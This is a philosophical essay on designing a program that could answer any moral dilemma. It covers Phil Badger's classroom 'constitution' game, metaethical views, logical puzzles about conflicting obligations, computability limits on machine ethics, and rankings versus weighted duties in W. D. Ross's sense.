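# Designing a program that answers any moral dilemma: which principles it would need and whether people could agree on them

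## The thought experiment and the classroom game behind it

Ethics is the study of how people ought to act, and much of it is a search for principles. A principle is a general statement, such as "prevent suffering" or "do not lie", that applies to many situations. Principles are hard to combine because two that both seem sound can call for incompatible actions in the same situation. A choice between such actions is a moral dilemma, though some philosophers reserve the term for cases in which every available action is wrong. A decision procedure is a method that reaches a verdict by following fixed steps, without fresh judgement in each case. No decision procedure for moral dilemmas has won general acceptance.

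In *The Morality Machine* (*Philosophy Now*, September/October 2014), Phil Badger asked readers to imagine a computer that could answer any moral dilemma, and then to imagine how people might write its program. Badger teaches philosophy, sociology and psychology in Sheffield, England. In his thought experiment, people of many backgrounds and cultures would meet to debate moral problems and the principles for deciding them. Some would propose a single principle, such as doing for others what you would want them to do for you. Others would want a hierarchy, in which the higher principles moderate the lower ones without cancelling them. He expected the project to need vast numbers of people and perhaps a very long time.

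He also saw how it could fail. The conversation might never end, or people who could not change their outlook might settle their differences by violence. Badger set both worries aside by assuming that progress is possible. This is a large assumption. It commits him to a kind of moral realism, the view that there are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks, and it requires argument to stop somewhere. Two friends discussing euthanasia can stop with the matter half settled after one has shifted the other's view a little, but the machine's builders have nothing to program unless people can recognise some set of principles as the right one for every moral question.

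In Philosophy Now's *Letters*, Paul Mealing of Melbourne argued that a morality machine is a contradiction in terms, because moral decisions need empathy and the machine's whole purpose is to avoid emotional input. Badger did want to put some distance between people and their gut feelings, and had been trying to do so in the classroom for years.

### The court of students

Nine years earlier, in *A Way of Thinking About Ethics* (2005), Badger had described a game he devised for an ethics course. His students played the judges of a new UK Supreme Court. Before they heard any case, they had to write the court's constitution, Badger's word for a settled list of principles in order of priority. He supplied possible principles, which the students debated and ranked. They then applied the ranking to cases he had made up. They could not change any of their principles until they had looked at at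 least five cases. Badger made this rule because he expected them to turn against their own lists as soon as they had to use them.

The game adapts a thought experiment by the American philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing the principles of a just society without knowing what place they would have in it. Badger had two objections to Rawls in mind. Communitarians, who think of people as inseparable from their communities, objected that a chooser without anything that defines a person would be nobody at all, rather than an unbiased judge. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that a thought experiment cannot replace actual people reasoning with one another. Badger was still considering the communitarian objection two decades later, when he noted in his review *Free and Equal by Daniel Chandler* (2026) that, if it is right, the critical distance Rawls claimed for his choosers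 is an illusion.

He tried to avoid these problems by using real students, who kept their own cultures, genders and class backgrounds. He hoped to show that such people could still reach a workable consensus on core values, and he called the class a kind of philosophical laboratory for testing that hypothesis. Real people also bring their biases. The rule about five cases restores a little of the impartiality that Rawls's device was meant to provide. Although the students know who they are, they write the constitution without knowing which cases they will have to use it to decide.

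Most of the students thought a principle about preventing suffering very important, and several ranked it first. Badger then gave them the case of a man in great pain who is terrified of death and does not know his illness is terminal. His family want him to be given a lethal dose of painkillers disguised as a routine injection. The students thought this a gross violation of his human rights, but they also felt obliged to accept that it was the best way to minimise suffering.

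Their ranking was consequentialist. In consequentialist ethics, an action is right or wrong chiefly because of the consequences that a person intends or can foresee. In deontological ethics (from the Greek for duty), some actions are wrong however good their results. Badger's *How To Get Off Our Trolleys* (2011) gives an example where the two lead to different answers. You are hiding a Jewish family from the Nazis, and an SS officer at the door asks whether you have seen them. A consequentialist would lie as convincingly as possible. Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century philosopher whose ethics is the standard example of deontological ethics, thought lying was always wrong. On Badger's reading, he would let you withhold the information but not lie to the officer.

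Some students took a deontological approach and gave priority to respect for autonomy, a person's capacity to direct their own life. They did no better, because to be consistent they had to make front seat belts optional and let adults have class A drugs, which carry the heaviest penalties in British drug law. A few libertarians asked whether the others wanted to ban hang-gliding as well. The others replied that seat belts and tax-funded health services had saved thousands of people. Most of the class wanted neither extreme.

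In the 2014 article, Badger calls the result "mayhem". Frustrated players most often demanded permission to rewrite their constitutions for each case, according to how they felt about it. He refused. They could reorder the principles as they learned from applying them, but the goal remained one list, in one order, for every case. He wanted to stop moral discussion from becoming a search for reasons to justify what people had already decided on instinct. The problem is even clearer with a computer program, because if users rewrite it whenever they dislike its output, they are making the decisions themselves.

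Part of the trouble was the ranking itself. Badger had taken from Rawls the idea of a lexical order, in which a lower principle counts only when every higher one is satisfied or has no bearing on the choice. Dictionaries order words this way, using the second letter only to sort words that share the first. So if the top principle is very broad, the ones below it rarely affect the decision. A seat-belt law interferes with people's choices, so a court that puts autonomy as such at the top must strike the law down without considering the lives it saves.

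Badger's remedy was to narrow the top principle. He suggested to the students that it should protect only a person's large-scale concept of the good, meaning the commitments and choices without which that person's life would lose its meaning for them. A choice of partner, career or religion belongs here. Driving without a seat belt does not, so there the principle about suffering can decide. He then introduced a third principle, for people who are not yet in a position to exercise their autonomy fully. In the 2014 version the list runs, in substance:

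1. Do not coerce autonomous people, or interfere with them, in their large-scale concepts of the good.
2. Minimise suffering where possible, by stepping in and not just by refraining from harm.
3. Promote the autonomy of those who could become autonomous, for example by educating children.

### What the agreement is worth

Most players came to accept this list, and Badger acknowledges that he "managed to convince the vast majority". He was their teacher, and he had supplied the candidate principles, devised the cases that broke the students' own rankings, proposed the key wording of the top principle and introduced the third. Their agreement is at least as good evidence of his persuasiveness as of a morality that people share.

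Badger's project depends on people changing their minds when they hear good reasons, and the narrower principle does solve a problem the students had run into themselves. But the game gives us no way to tell how much the students were persuaded by the reasons and how much by the standing of the man who gave them.

In his two articles, Badger also does not report how many people played, how many accepted the list, or how many held out. His hypothesis was about people of different cultures, genders and classes, but he does not say how opinion differed among these groups. He had no comparison group, such as a class that argued over the same cases without a proposal from its teacher. He does record some dissent over the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it towards one. Badger would divert it. Some of his students would not, and they asked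 for an extra principle against causing suffering, ranked second. He argued against the amendment and kept his list unchanged.

Badger's *Materialism, Freedom & Ethics* (2023) gives the same three principles in the same order, slightly reworded, and describes consensus as the best proxy for moral truth that people can manage. The book is evidence that Badger's own view is settled, but it adds no new players to the count.

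A Princeton classroom study, *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition* (Oktar, Lerner and colleagues, 2023), followed 137 students through an introductory course in moral philosophy, alongside 62 students who were not taking it. At the start and end of the semester, both groups rated controversial actions, such as eating meat and euthanasia, on a seven-point scale from morally wrong to morally right. The researchers had registered their main comparisons in advance. Over the twelve controversies in the analysis, the philosophy students were more likely to switch sides, and their views moved about a quarter of a point further than the other students' did. The researchers saw no change on two more topics, seat-belt laws and vaccine mandates, which the lecturers had run out of time to cover.

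So a philosophy course can change moral views, and it seems to change them on the topics the class discusses. Students chose whether to take the course, which weakens the comparison somewhat, although the two groups held similar views at the start. The changes in view were also associated with less reliance on intuition, and one of Badger's aims was to get his students to rely less on theirs. This makes it quite likely that his teaching changed his players' views, but it does not show that they moved towards his views because he was the teacher. Oktar and colleagues measured how much views changed but not in which direction, so their main result leaves open whether the Princeton students moved closer to their lecturers or to each other.

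Badger's test could be improved without much difficulty by having two classes play the same game, with one teacher arguing for Badger's list and the other arguing just as warmly for a rival list, perhaps the one with the students' extra principle. Each student would privately write down a ranking before the first case and again after the last. If each class ended up with its own teacher's list, the game would have measured the teachers' influence, but if both ended up with the same list, that result would be much closer to the evidence Badger wanted.

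As things stand, the mayhem is the more believable of Badger's two results, because the students who asked to rewrite their constitutions were resisting their teacher, while those who accepted the three principles were agreeing with him. But Badger chose cases that would strain the rankings. The mayhem therefore shows that students find a fixed list hard to stick to in hard cases, but it gives little evidence of how often such a list would fail in ordinary ones.

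### The steps of the job

To turn the thought experiment into a real project, the builders have to decide what counts as a correct answer, or nobody could tell whether the machine works. They also have to choose the form of the principles. Badger chose a ranked list, and his students' trouble with seat belts came as much from the ranking as from the values in it. The builders then have to test the principles, preferably on cases that the principles' supporters did not pick. Finally, they have to gather people from well beyond one school in Sheffield and look for agreement among them, using a method that could also show that they disagree.

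The builders also have to decide when to stop debating the program. Badger maintains against his critics that the conversation about morality has an end point, but a few paragraphs later he doubts that it can end in an ultimate solution. He is still sure that some answers are better than others. If his doubt is right, the builders will have to switch the machine on while people are still arguing about the program.

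## What would make an answer correct, and whether every dilemma has one

Before anyone can test the machine, its builders need a specification. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, offered one. They were a philosopher and two computer scientists who wanted an ethical theory precise enough for a computer to follow, and they set four tests for it:

- Consistency: no action comes out both right and wrong in the same circumstances.
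- Completeness: the theory gives guidance in any dilemma a person might face.
- Practicality: people can actually follow it.
- Agreement with intuition: what it requires and forbids matches the intuitions of expert ethicists.

The program JEREMY applies hedonistic act utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one likely to produce the most net pleasure, counting everyone equally. For each possible action, it asks the user to rate how pleasant the result would be for each person affected, from −2 to 2, and how likely that result is (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). It multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds up the products and recommends the action with the highest total.

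In an invented case, a surgeon could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. If the user enters 2 for everyone who lives and −2 for everyone who dies, all very likely, killing the patient scores 6.4 and refusing scores −6.4, so JEREMY recommends the killing. Anderson and colleagues think the theory is consistent and complete and can be made practical, but most ethicists reject it because of results like this one.

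Completeness and agreement with intuition can also conflict, whatever the theory. Anderson and colleagues accept that even experts disagree about the correct answer to some dilemmas. A program that skips those dilemmas is incomplete, but if it answers them, there is no agreed expert verdict to check its answers against. Anderson and colleagues preferred to start with an adviser that leaves difficult decisions to its user. That is sensible in a hospital, but Badger wanted a machine that answers everything, and the disputed cases are the ones people would most want to ask it about.

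Another problem with using expert intuition as the standard is that the machine could never correct the experts. Badger devised his game partly to get some distance from gut feelings. When a consistent theory and the experts disagree about a case, either could be wrong, and the builders cannot tell which without some idea of what makes an answer correct.

### What the answers would be true of

Badger approaches this by comparing an argument about liquorice with one about a film. If you like liquorice and your friend finds it horrid, there is nothing more to discuss. If you disagree about a film, you can talk about the direction, the acting and whether it was a satire that one of you missed, and your friend may change their mind for a reason.

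Emotivists think a moral statement expresses an attitude, much as calling liquorice nice does, and that attitudes are neither true nor false. If they are right, the program's builders could discover only what people feel, and would be finished once they had counted the attitudes and picked a rule for combining them. The program could report that most people disapprove of an action, but someone who approved of it would not be mistaken. It would also be hard to say why ethicists' intuitions should count for more than anyone else's, since nobody is an expert on whether liquorice is nice.

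The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore thought that moral truths exist but are not part of the natural world, and that people perceive them through a faculty of intuition. On Badger's account of this view, some people may have defective moral vision, as some have defective colour vision, and discussion will not cure it. The builders would therefore look for people with good moral vision and record their judgments until they had covered enough cases. But if two observers disagreed, the builders could not tell which of them had the defect, because nobody has a test for moral vision equivalent to checking colour vision against the wavelength of light. A worldwide debate would not help either, because on this view people do not discover moral truths by giving reasons.

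The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin compared moral truth to the merits of a film. In his interpretive realism, moral truths are conclusions that people reach by giving reasons. On this view, the program's builders would look for the set of principles with the best overall case. They could stop when nobody had a better argument, but a new argument could reopen the matter. Even if everyone agreed on a set of principles, they might still be wrong.

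Constructivists hold that moral truths are whatever a suitable procedure of reasoning or agreement would produce. On this view, the builders would be finished once they had designed the procedure and run it. Its result could not be mistaken, because there would be no further moral fact to miss. The difficulty is deciding what makes a procedure suitable. If Badger's class was a procedure of reasoning or agreement, the worry about the teacher's influence is about whether it was suitable. Somebody has to defend the procedure before anyone can trust its result, and that defence will itself rely on values, such as the belief that everyone should have an equal say.

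Badger draws on the last two views. He describes the search for principles in Dworkin's terms, but he also writes that people construct morality. He adds that this does not make morality unreal, since people constructed the pyramids and governments too. This is a fair answer to someone who thinks that only natural objects are real. But many real governments have incompatible laws. If morality is real in the same way, different groups could build different machines, and none would have to be the correct one.

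His doubts about whether the moral conversation can end also affect what he compares morality to. Partway through the article he says ethics is closer to the deductive logic of mathematics than to the interpretation of cinema, but in the last paragraphs he says moral judgement is not like mathematics and is only "a little more objective than film criticism". The builders cannot work to both descriptions, because only the first suggests that a moral argument can be finished, as a proof can.

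His more modest claim, that some answers are clearly better than others, would be enough for a weaker machine. It could reject the clearly bad answers to a dilemma and leave people to argue about the rest. But more than one answer would often remain, and Badger's machine was meant to return only one.

### Whether disagreement counts against a right answer

People have argued about morality for thousands of years without reaching agreement, and some philosophers take this as evidence that there are no moral facts to discover. J. L. Mackie gave the best-known version of the argument in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), which points to how much moral codes differ between societies and periods. Mackie knew that disagreement alone proves little, since scientists disagree too. But he thought scientists usually disagree because their evidence is inadequate, whereas people's moral views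 mostly reflect the way they live. In his example, people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the reverse. If that is right, we can explain why moral codes differ without supposing that some societies perceive moral facts better than others.

The usual reply is that people share basic principles but apply them in different circumstances. Two peoples may care equally about their children and still have different customs because only one of them lives with famine. Mackie expected this reply and thought it explained only part of the disagreement. He argued that people often condemn an action because of an immediate reaction to it, not because they derived the verdict from a principle. Badger's students did something similar when they asked to rewrite their constitutions for each case.

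Mackie's argument is about the best explanation of moral disagreement, so it depends heavily on whether people would still disagree if they had all the facts and reasoned well. The philosopher Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), was hopeful that they would come to agree. He held that what people have reason to do depends on what they would want if they were fully rational, which roughly means having all the relevant information and desires that fit together. On this view, moral claims can be true only if fully rational people would want the same things done in the same circumstances. Smith found the history of moral argument encouraging, because people once disagreed deeply about slavery and now mostly do not.

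Critics reply that information and coherence do not determine which aims a person starts with. The American philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a Caligula with perfectly coherent desires whose only aim is to make other people suffer. More facts would help him do this without changing his aim. Smith's defenders can say that no fully rational person would have such an aim, but that puts a moral judgement into the definition of rationality. The builders would have to do the same, and they would need to know which aims to exclude before they started. The example of slavery also offers limited encouragement, because abolition took laws and wars as well as arguments.

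The British philosopher Derek Parfit made a similar prediction in *On What Matters* (2011). He claimed that people would have similar moral beliefs if they knew the relevant facts, used the same concepts, reflected carefully on the arguments and were free of distorting influences. He did not think that agreement makes moral beliefs true. But he conceded that if people would still disagree deeply under these conditions, it would be hard to believe that they can recognise moral truths at all.

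The weak point in Parfit's claim is the condition about distorting influences. If the only sign that someone's judgement is distorted is that they disagree with everyone else, no disagreement could count against the claim. To test it, the builders would have to list the distortions beforehand, such as self-interest or group loyalty, and detect them without relying on the person's moral views.

If Smith's ideal reasoners did not converge, there would be no moral truths for the builders to program. If Parfit's did not, the truths might still exist, but the builders would have little reason to trust anyone who claimed to have found them. No one can put real people in ideal conditions, so evidence about how far people disagree, and whether reflection brings them closer, bears only indirectly on whether either philosopher's ideal reasoners would converge.

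### When two obligations collide

Even if there are moral truths, some dilemmas may have no right answer, so the program might not be able to answer them all. Many hard choices do have a right answer. Plato's Socrates asks whether to return a borrowed weapon to a friend who is out of his mind, and almost everyone agrees that preventing harm matters more than repaying the debt. In other cases a right answer exists but nobody can know it. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) doesn't count these as genuine dilemmas either, because not knowing which action is wrong is different from every action being wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* defines a genuine dilemma as a situation in which a person ought to do each of two things and can do either but not both, and neither obligation overrides the other.

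Ranking the principles will not get rid of such cases, because a single principle can produce both obligations. Greenspan (1983) discusses an example from the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus, in which a doctor has two patients who need her equally and she can save only one. Badger's principle about minimising suffering applies equally to both patients, so ranking it above or below other principles does not determine which one she should save.

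Some philosophers deny that this can be a genuine dilemma, because with two plausible principles it leads to a contradiction:

1. The doctor ought to save Ann.
2. The doctor ought to save Ben.
3. She cannot save both.
4. If someone ought to do one thing and ought to do another, they ought to do both. Philosophers call this rule agglomeration.
5. If someone ought to do something, they can do it ("ought implies can").
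6. From 1, 2 and 4, the doctor ought to save both.
7. From 3 and 5, it is not true that the doctor ought to save both.

A contradiction is worse for a program than for a person, who can notice it and carry on. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so a program that reasoned classically could derive that the doctor ought to poison both of them. Logicians have built systems that avoid this problem, and *Modal Extensions of CLoN with Bi-neighborhood Semantics* (2026) points to one, called CLuND, that can accept contradictory obligations without everything following from them. A program using such a logic could print lines 6 and 7 together without crashing, but that would not help the doctor decide what to do.

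The British philosopher Bernard Williams rejected line 4. In his 1965 essay *Ethical Consistency*, he argued that people in this position think they ought to do each of the two things, but not that they ought to do both. On his view, the program should print "save Ann" and "save Ben" as separate obligations and never combine them.

But ordinary reasoning often needs to combine obligations. Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, borrows the case of a pacifist who ought to fight in the army or do alternative service, but ought not to fight. Clearly he ought to do alternative service, but a program that never combines obligations cannot work this out. Beirlaen therefore proposes that the program combine two obligations only when both can be met.

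This is better, but it needs more work before anyone could program it. Standard logics of obligation also let a program weaken an obligation, inferring "save Ann or rob the pharmacy" from "save Ann". The doctor could save Ben and rob the pharmacy, so Beirlaen's rule allows the program to print "save Ben, and either save Ann or rob the pharmacy". Since she cannot save both patients, she can obey only by saving Ben and robbing the pharmacy. The full system, which Beirlaen left for later work, would have to block this inference as well.

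Other defenders of dilemmas, such as E. J. Lemmon and Roger Trigg, gave up line 5 instead. A program built on their view could print "save both" as a literal instruction, even though nobody could carry it out. That answer might describe the doctor's situation accurately, but it fails the test of practicality.

Marcus also thought that dilemmas are real, but she denied that they make a moral code inconsistent. She proposed that a set of rules is consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in every circumstance. By that definition, "save Ann" and "save Ben" are consistent, since the hospital might have had two doctors. But the definition does not remove the contradiction between lines 6 and 7, so anyone who follows Marcus still has to give up one of the lines above them. It also does not help the doctor choose whom to save. Marcus concluded that people should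 arrange their lives and institutions so that such conflicts arise less often. A program built on her view would tell the doctor that she has both obligations, and it might recommend that the hospital hire more staff.

Critics of genuine dilemmas have another argument, which uses neither line 4 nor line 5. If the doctor cannot save both patients, then saving Ben involves not saving Ann. Suppose that whenever people ought to do something, they also ought to do whatever it necessarily involves. Then, because the doctor ought to save Ben, she ought not to save Ann. But she also ought to save Ann, so the same action is both obligatory and forbidden, which the consistency test of Anderson and colleagues rules out.

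Williams's remedy does not help here, because the argument never combines the two obligations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that defenders of dilemmas commonly reply by denying that people who ought to do something also ought to do whatever it involves. Giving up that principle would be a serious loss for a program. If a surgeon ought to operate, and operating properly involves washing her hands, the program should be able to work out that she ought to wash her hands.

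The alternative is to deny that the doctor faces a genuine dilemma. In *Moral conflict and its structure*, Brink (1994) accepts that some conflicts have no solution, in that neither obligation overrides the other. But he treats the two obligations as prima facie duties, W. D. Ross's term for duties that hold unless something weightier overrides them. On this view, the doctor's only obligation, all things considered, is to satisfy one or the other, so the program should print "save either one".

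Answering "either one" looks like the best choice for the builders. It is consistent, it tells the doctor what she may do, and it passes the completeness test, which requires guidance but not a unique action. It also fits what most people believe about rescues, since few would say that someone who can save only one of two drowning people does wrong whichever she saves. But its convenience does not show that it is true. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi camp makes a mother choose which of her two children will live, and will have both killed if she refuses. Many readers find "either one" a poor description of her position. The program could soften the answer by adding that whoever makes such a choice may owe something to the person they did not save, such as an explanation to the family. People can usually carry out this further duty, so it would not bring back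 the contradiction.

The doctor's options are equally good, but in some conflicts the options may not be comparable at all. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied France torn between staying with his mother and leaving to fight the Germans. A slight improvement in Ann's chances of recovery might decide the doctor's case, but a slightly more useful post in the army would probably not decide the student's, which suggests that his options were not equal to begin with. *The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas* explains the American philosopher Thomas Nagel's argument that values have several sources and that people cannot always compare them. The program could still print "either" for the student, but it could not reach that answer by giving each option a single score, because the scores would always make the options equal or one better than the other.

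### What computation rules out

Even if every dilemma has a correct answer, a computer might be unable to find it. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) show this with a trolley case in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. An engineer with a criminal past has written the software for a railway switch. The software may contain hidden instructions that will one day send a train at some workers. She hands over the complete code, and a robot must detain her if the code is malicious and release her if it is safe. One of these is the right thing to do, and the code contains all the information the robot needs. But Englert and colleagues proved that no program can get every case of this kind right.

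Their proof relies on the halting problem, which is to write a program that can determine, for any program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no such program can exist. If someone had written one, called Checker, they could use it to write a second program, Contrary. Contrary would take the text of any program and use Checker to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. If Checker's answer was yes, Contrary would run forever, and if it was no, Contrary would stop. Contrary would therefore do the opposite of what Checker predicted when given its own text, so Checker would be wrong about at least one program.

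Englert and colleagues then build the halting problem into the railway software. When a signal arrives, the software runs another program for as many steps as the signal is long, and sends the train at the workers only if that program stops within those steps. The software always finishes quickly, but whether any signal could endanger the workers depends on whether the other program would eventually stop. A robot that always judged the engineer correctly would therefore have solved the halting problem.

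The result is solid, but it depends on strong assumptions. The robot must handle every possible piece of software and signals of any length, always reach a verdict, and never be wrong. The theorem shows that every robot will fail in some cases, but not how often, and Englert and colleagues accept that such cases might be rare and artificial. They make no claim about whether a human guard would do better, so their proof is not a reason to prefer human judges.

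Turing showed that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) argues from this halting problem that a computer cannot determine in advance whether it will find a solution or search forever, and treats this as a basic limit on all artificial agents. This goes too far, because programmers can prove that many particular programs stop. Badger's machine, for example, will stop if it checks a fixed list of options against three principles and each check stops.

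Certifying the machine before anyone uses it raises a related difficulty. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends Turing's result to almost any question about what programs compute. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes from it that no inspector's program could certify safe behaviour over an unlimited range of inputs. However, Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that the theorem does not, in general, rule out deciding whether a machine has a trait such as being moral.

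The builders can avoid much of this dispute because they do not have to certify every possible program. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) point out that if a machine always stops and its inputs have a fixed length, an inspector could in principle test every input. However, an input of L bits has 2^L possible values, which is usually far too many to test. Melo and colleagues suggest a method that needs less computation, in which a second program judges each answer before it goes out and replaces any bad answer with an acceptable one.

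To use this method, a morality machine would need a program that can tell good moral answers from bad ones, which is what its builders were trying to write in the first place. The method also requires an acceptable substitute for every input. If there are genuine dilemmas in which every action is wrong, and the machine must name an action, there is no acceptable substitute for those inputs.

Limits on input and running time ensure that the machine finishes, but not that it is fast or accurate. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, distinguishes problems that no algorithm can solve from problems that would take an algorithm too long. He illustrates the second kind with a salad bar. If the taste of each ingredient depends on what else is in the bowl, finding the best salad from 30 ingredients means comparing 1,073,741,823 combinations, which would take about 34 years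 at one a second. An aid agency choosing among 30 projects that affect one another would face the same number of combinations. A computer that compared a billion combinations a second would need about a second for 30 projects, but some 40 trillion years for 100.

Stenseke finds similar problems in rule-based and virtue-based theories, and concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. An imperfect machine could choose the best option it finds in the time available. Badger's second principle is to minimise suffering only "where possible", which the builders could read as allowing this.

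The builders could also change the task. Englert and colleagues recommend that the makers of intelligent machines supply a computer-checkable proof that their software does what it should. If the railway engineer had to do the same, the robot would only need to check her proof, and checking a finite proof always ends. But she might have written safe software and be unable to prove it. The builders would then have to decide whether the robot holds her, which as a rule will sometimes lock up an innocent person, or lets her go, which will sometimes put the workers in danger.

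## One rule, a ranking, weights or judgement: the form the principles could take

Even if the builders agreed on every relevant fact and value, the machine's answer would still depend on the form of its principles. The Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross illustrates this with a case in *The Right and the Good* (1930). You have promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, and on the way you could help the victims of a serious accident. Ross thought you would be justified in breaking the appointment.

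This version adds a third option and invented scores. Fidelity measures how well you keep your word, and benefit measures how much good you do. If you phone for help, an ambulance comes, but later than you could have given first aid.

| Option | Fidelity | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the appointment | 2 | 0 |
| Stop and help | −4 | 9 |
| Phone for help and arrive late | −1 | 5 |

A program that used only the benefit scores would recommend stopping, while one that ranked fidelity first would recommend keeping the appointment and leaving the victims in the road. A program that weighted the two scores and added them could recommend any of the three options, depending on the weights. Some philosophers think no fixed principles would be enough, because somebody has to look at the situation and judge.

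### A single principle

Badger's example of a single principle is the Golden Rule, under which you do for others what you would want them to do for you. The input is what you would want in the other person's position. The rule works quite well for the accident, because you would want someone to stop if you were lying in the road. But the friend is also waiting, and the rule gives no method for combining the claims of two people who want different things. Kant objected in 1785 that a criminal could use the rule to argue against being punished, since the judge would not want to go to prison either.

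The answer also depends on who is asking. Someone who would rather bleed than accept help from a stranger could enter the same accident and be told to walk past. You could fix the rule by asking what you would want if you had the other person's wishes as well as their position. But if several people were involved, you would have to weigh all their wishes together, and the British philosopher R. M. Hare argued that this leads to a form of utilitarianism.

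The program JEREMY is named after Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who proposed doing this kind of moral arithmetic with pleasure. Anderson and colleagues think an ideal version could follow Bentham's theory better than a person, because it would do the sums exactly, favour nobody and consider every possible action. But Wallach points out in *The Challenge of Moral Machines* that a computer would need extensive knowledge of the world, human psychology and the effects of actions to work out the greatest good. JEREMY gets this knowledge by asking its user for rough estimates, so its answers are only as accurate as those estimates, even though its arithmetic is exact.

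JEREMY's calculation also leaves out whether you made a promise. Suppose you can either meet the friend you promised to meet or help a stranger, and both actions are equally likely to produce the same amount of pleasure. JEREMY would rate them equally correct, but Ross would not hesitate to keep the promise. He also imagined a case in which keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good for one person and breaking it would produce 1,001 for someone else. A theory that requires you to produce the most good would require you to break the promise for one extra unit, but Ross thought that only a much larger difference could justify breaking it.

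Utilitarians can reply that the totals should include the damage that broken promises do to trust, but that damage is finite, so Ross could add it and still construct a case in which breaking the promise comes out one unit ahead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) gives another of his examples, in which a dying man leaves you his property because you promise to give it to someone who knows nothing about it. If you secretly gave it to a person who could use it better, nobody would be disappointed and trust would not suffer. Ross thought this would be outrageous. His own account also has some trouble with this case, because he thought of keeping a promise as bringing some satisfaction to the person it was made to, who is now dead.

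A committed utilitarian can accept the conclusion and say that people attach too much importance to promises. That position is coherent, but the builders could not check it from JEREMY's output, which is the same whether or not anyone made a promise.

If the program uses a single principle, most of the moral argument is about which one to choose. Rautenbach and Keet (2020), in *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories*, applied four theories to a version of the trolley problem in which a railway company's computer controls the switch. They concluded that utilitarianism favours diverting the train towards the lone worker, and that egoism on the company's behalf does too, because five deaths would bring worse publicity than one. They read Kant's ethics and the Ten Commandments as forbidding the computer to divert the train.

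They propose a machine that can switch between theories to suit the person or business it works for. That might please more users, but it would mean giving up Badger's aim of one program for everyone. Even a program with only one principle needs somebody to interpret it, and their interpretation of Kant is open to dispute. They hold that diverting the train treats the worker as a mere means to saving the others. But diverting it would save them just as well if he had stayed at home, so many Kantians would deny that it uses him at all.

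### A ranking

A ranking needs much less information than a sum, because the program has to know which option does best on each principle but never has to compare an amount of fidelity with an amount of benefit. Its verdicts are also easy to explain, because the reason is always the highest principle on which the best options differ. Ross attributed roughly this kind of theory to Kant, in which duties such as keeping promises and paying debts may never be broken to relieve distress.

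If fidelity ranks first in the appointment case, the benefit scores make no difference. Stopping could score 9,000 for benefit instead of 9, and the program's answer would still be to meet your friend. The lower principle only breaks ties, and ties become rarer as the builders measure the top principle more precisely. If they recorded lateness to the second, the program would rule out even a ten-second pause to call an ambulance.

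If benefit ranks first instead, the promise affects the choice only when two options do exactly the same amount of good. Neither order selects phoning for help, because phoning comes second on both scores and a ranking only selects an option that does best on its top principle.

Rawls noted in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that later principles will never come into play unless the earlier ones have limited application and people can actually satisfy them. Badger follows the same idea when he narrows his principle about autonomy. But a narrow principle can still produce strange results if it comes first. Rawls gave basic rights priority over the distribution of social benefits, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether a massive gain for the worst-off might justify a trivial violation of someone's rights.

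It might seem that the builders could simply ignore small differences on the top principle. Suppose they let benefit decide whenever two options differ by no more than one point of fidelity, and there are three options:

- A scores 2 for fidelity and 0 for benefit.
- B scores 1 for each.
- C scores 0 for fidelity and 2 for benefit.

B beats A and C beats B on benefit, but A beats C because the fidelity gap between them is two points. Every option loses to another, so the program has no best answer. A fixed cutoff, such as counting the promise as kept if you arrive within fifteen minutes, avoids this circle. But one more minute of delay then matters enormously, even though the first fifteen made no difference.

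The best argument for a ranking is that people sometimes want a guarantee. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (Baum, Hermanns and Speith, 2019) describes an imaginary hospital robot that looks after three patients. Its tasks range from fetching water to resuscitation. One patient needs resuscitating now, but if the robot does it, its battery will be too low to reach the charging station. Other patients will probably need resuscitating later. If the robot maximises expected benefit, it may go to recharge instead of resuscitating the patient.

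Baum and colleagues think the robot should save the patient in front of it. They add that even people who disagree have a reason not to build a robot that would leave the patient, because nobody who had watched it leave would trust it. They therefore want explicit principles that rule out some actions whatever the expected benefit. They rank their principles by priority, but several can share a rank.

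More people might die because of this guarantee, since the robot will be unable to help the later patients if the forecast is right. The point about trust is partly about consequences, and Baum and colleagues accept that a consequentialist full moral agent could take it into account. Their argument is stronger for robots that cannot foresee how people will react, including any that builders are likely to make soon. But principles that share a rank can still conflict, and the builders then need some way to weigh them.

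### Weighted duties

Ross rejected both the single principle and the exceptionless rule. He thought that your neighbour may be someone you could benefit, but may also be someone to whom you have made a promise or owe a debt, and that each of these relations gives you a prima facie duty. His first list had seven kinds of duty:

- fidelity, which is keeping promises and not lying
- reparation for wrongs you have done
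- gratitude for what others have done for you
- justice, by which he meant matching happiness to merit
- beneficence, or improving other people's lives
- self-improvement
- non-maleficence, or not injuring others

W. D. Ross argued that justice and self-improvement fall under a general duty to produce as much good as possible, which leaves five basic duties. He didn't claim that the list was complete. In his view, you ought, all things considered, to do whatever has the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness. Keeping a promise normally comes before doing good, but you should break a trivial promise when doing so would achieve a very great good.

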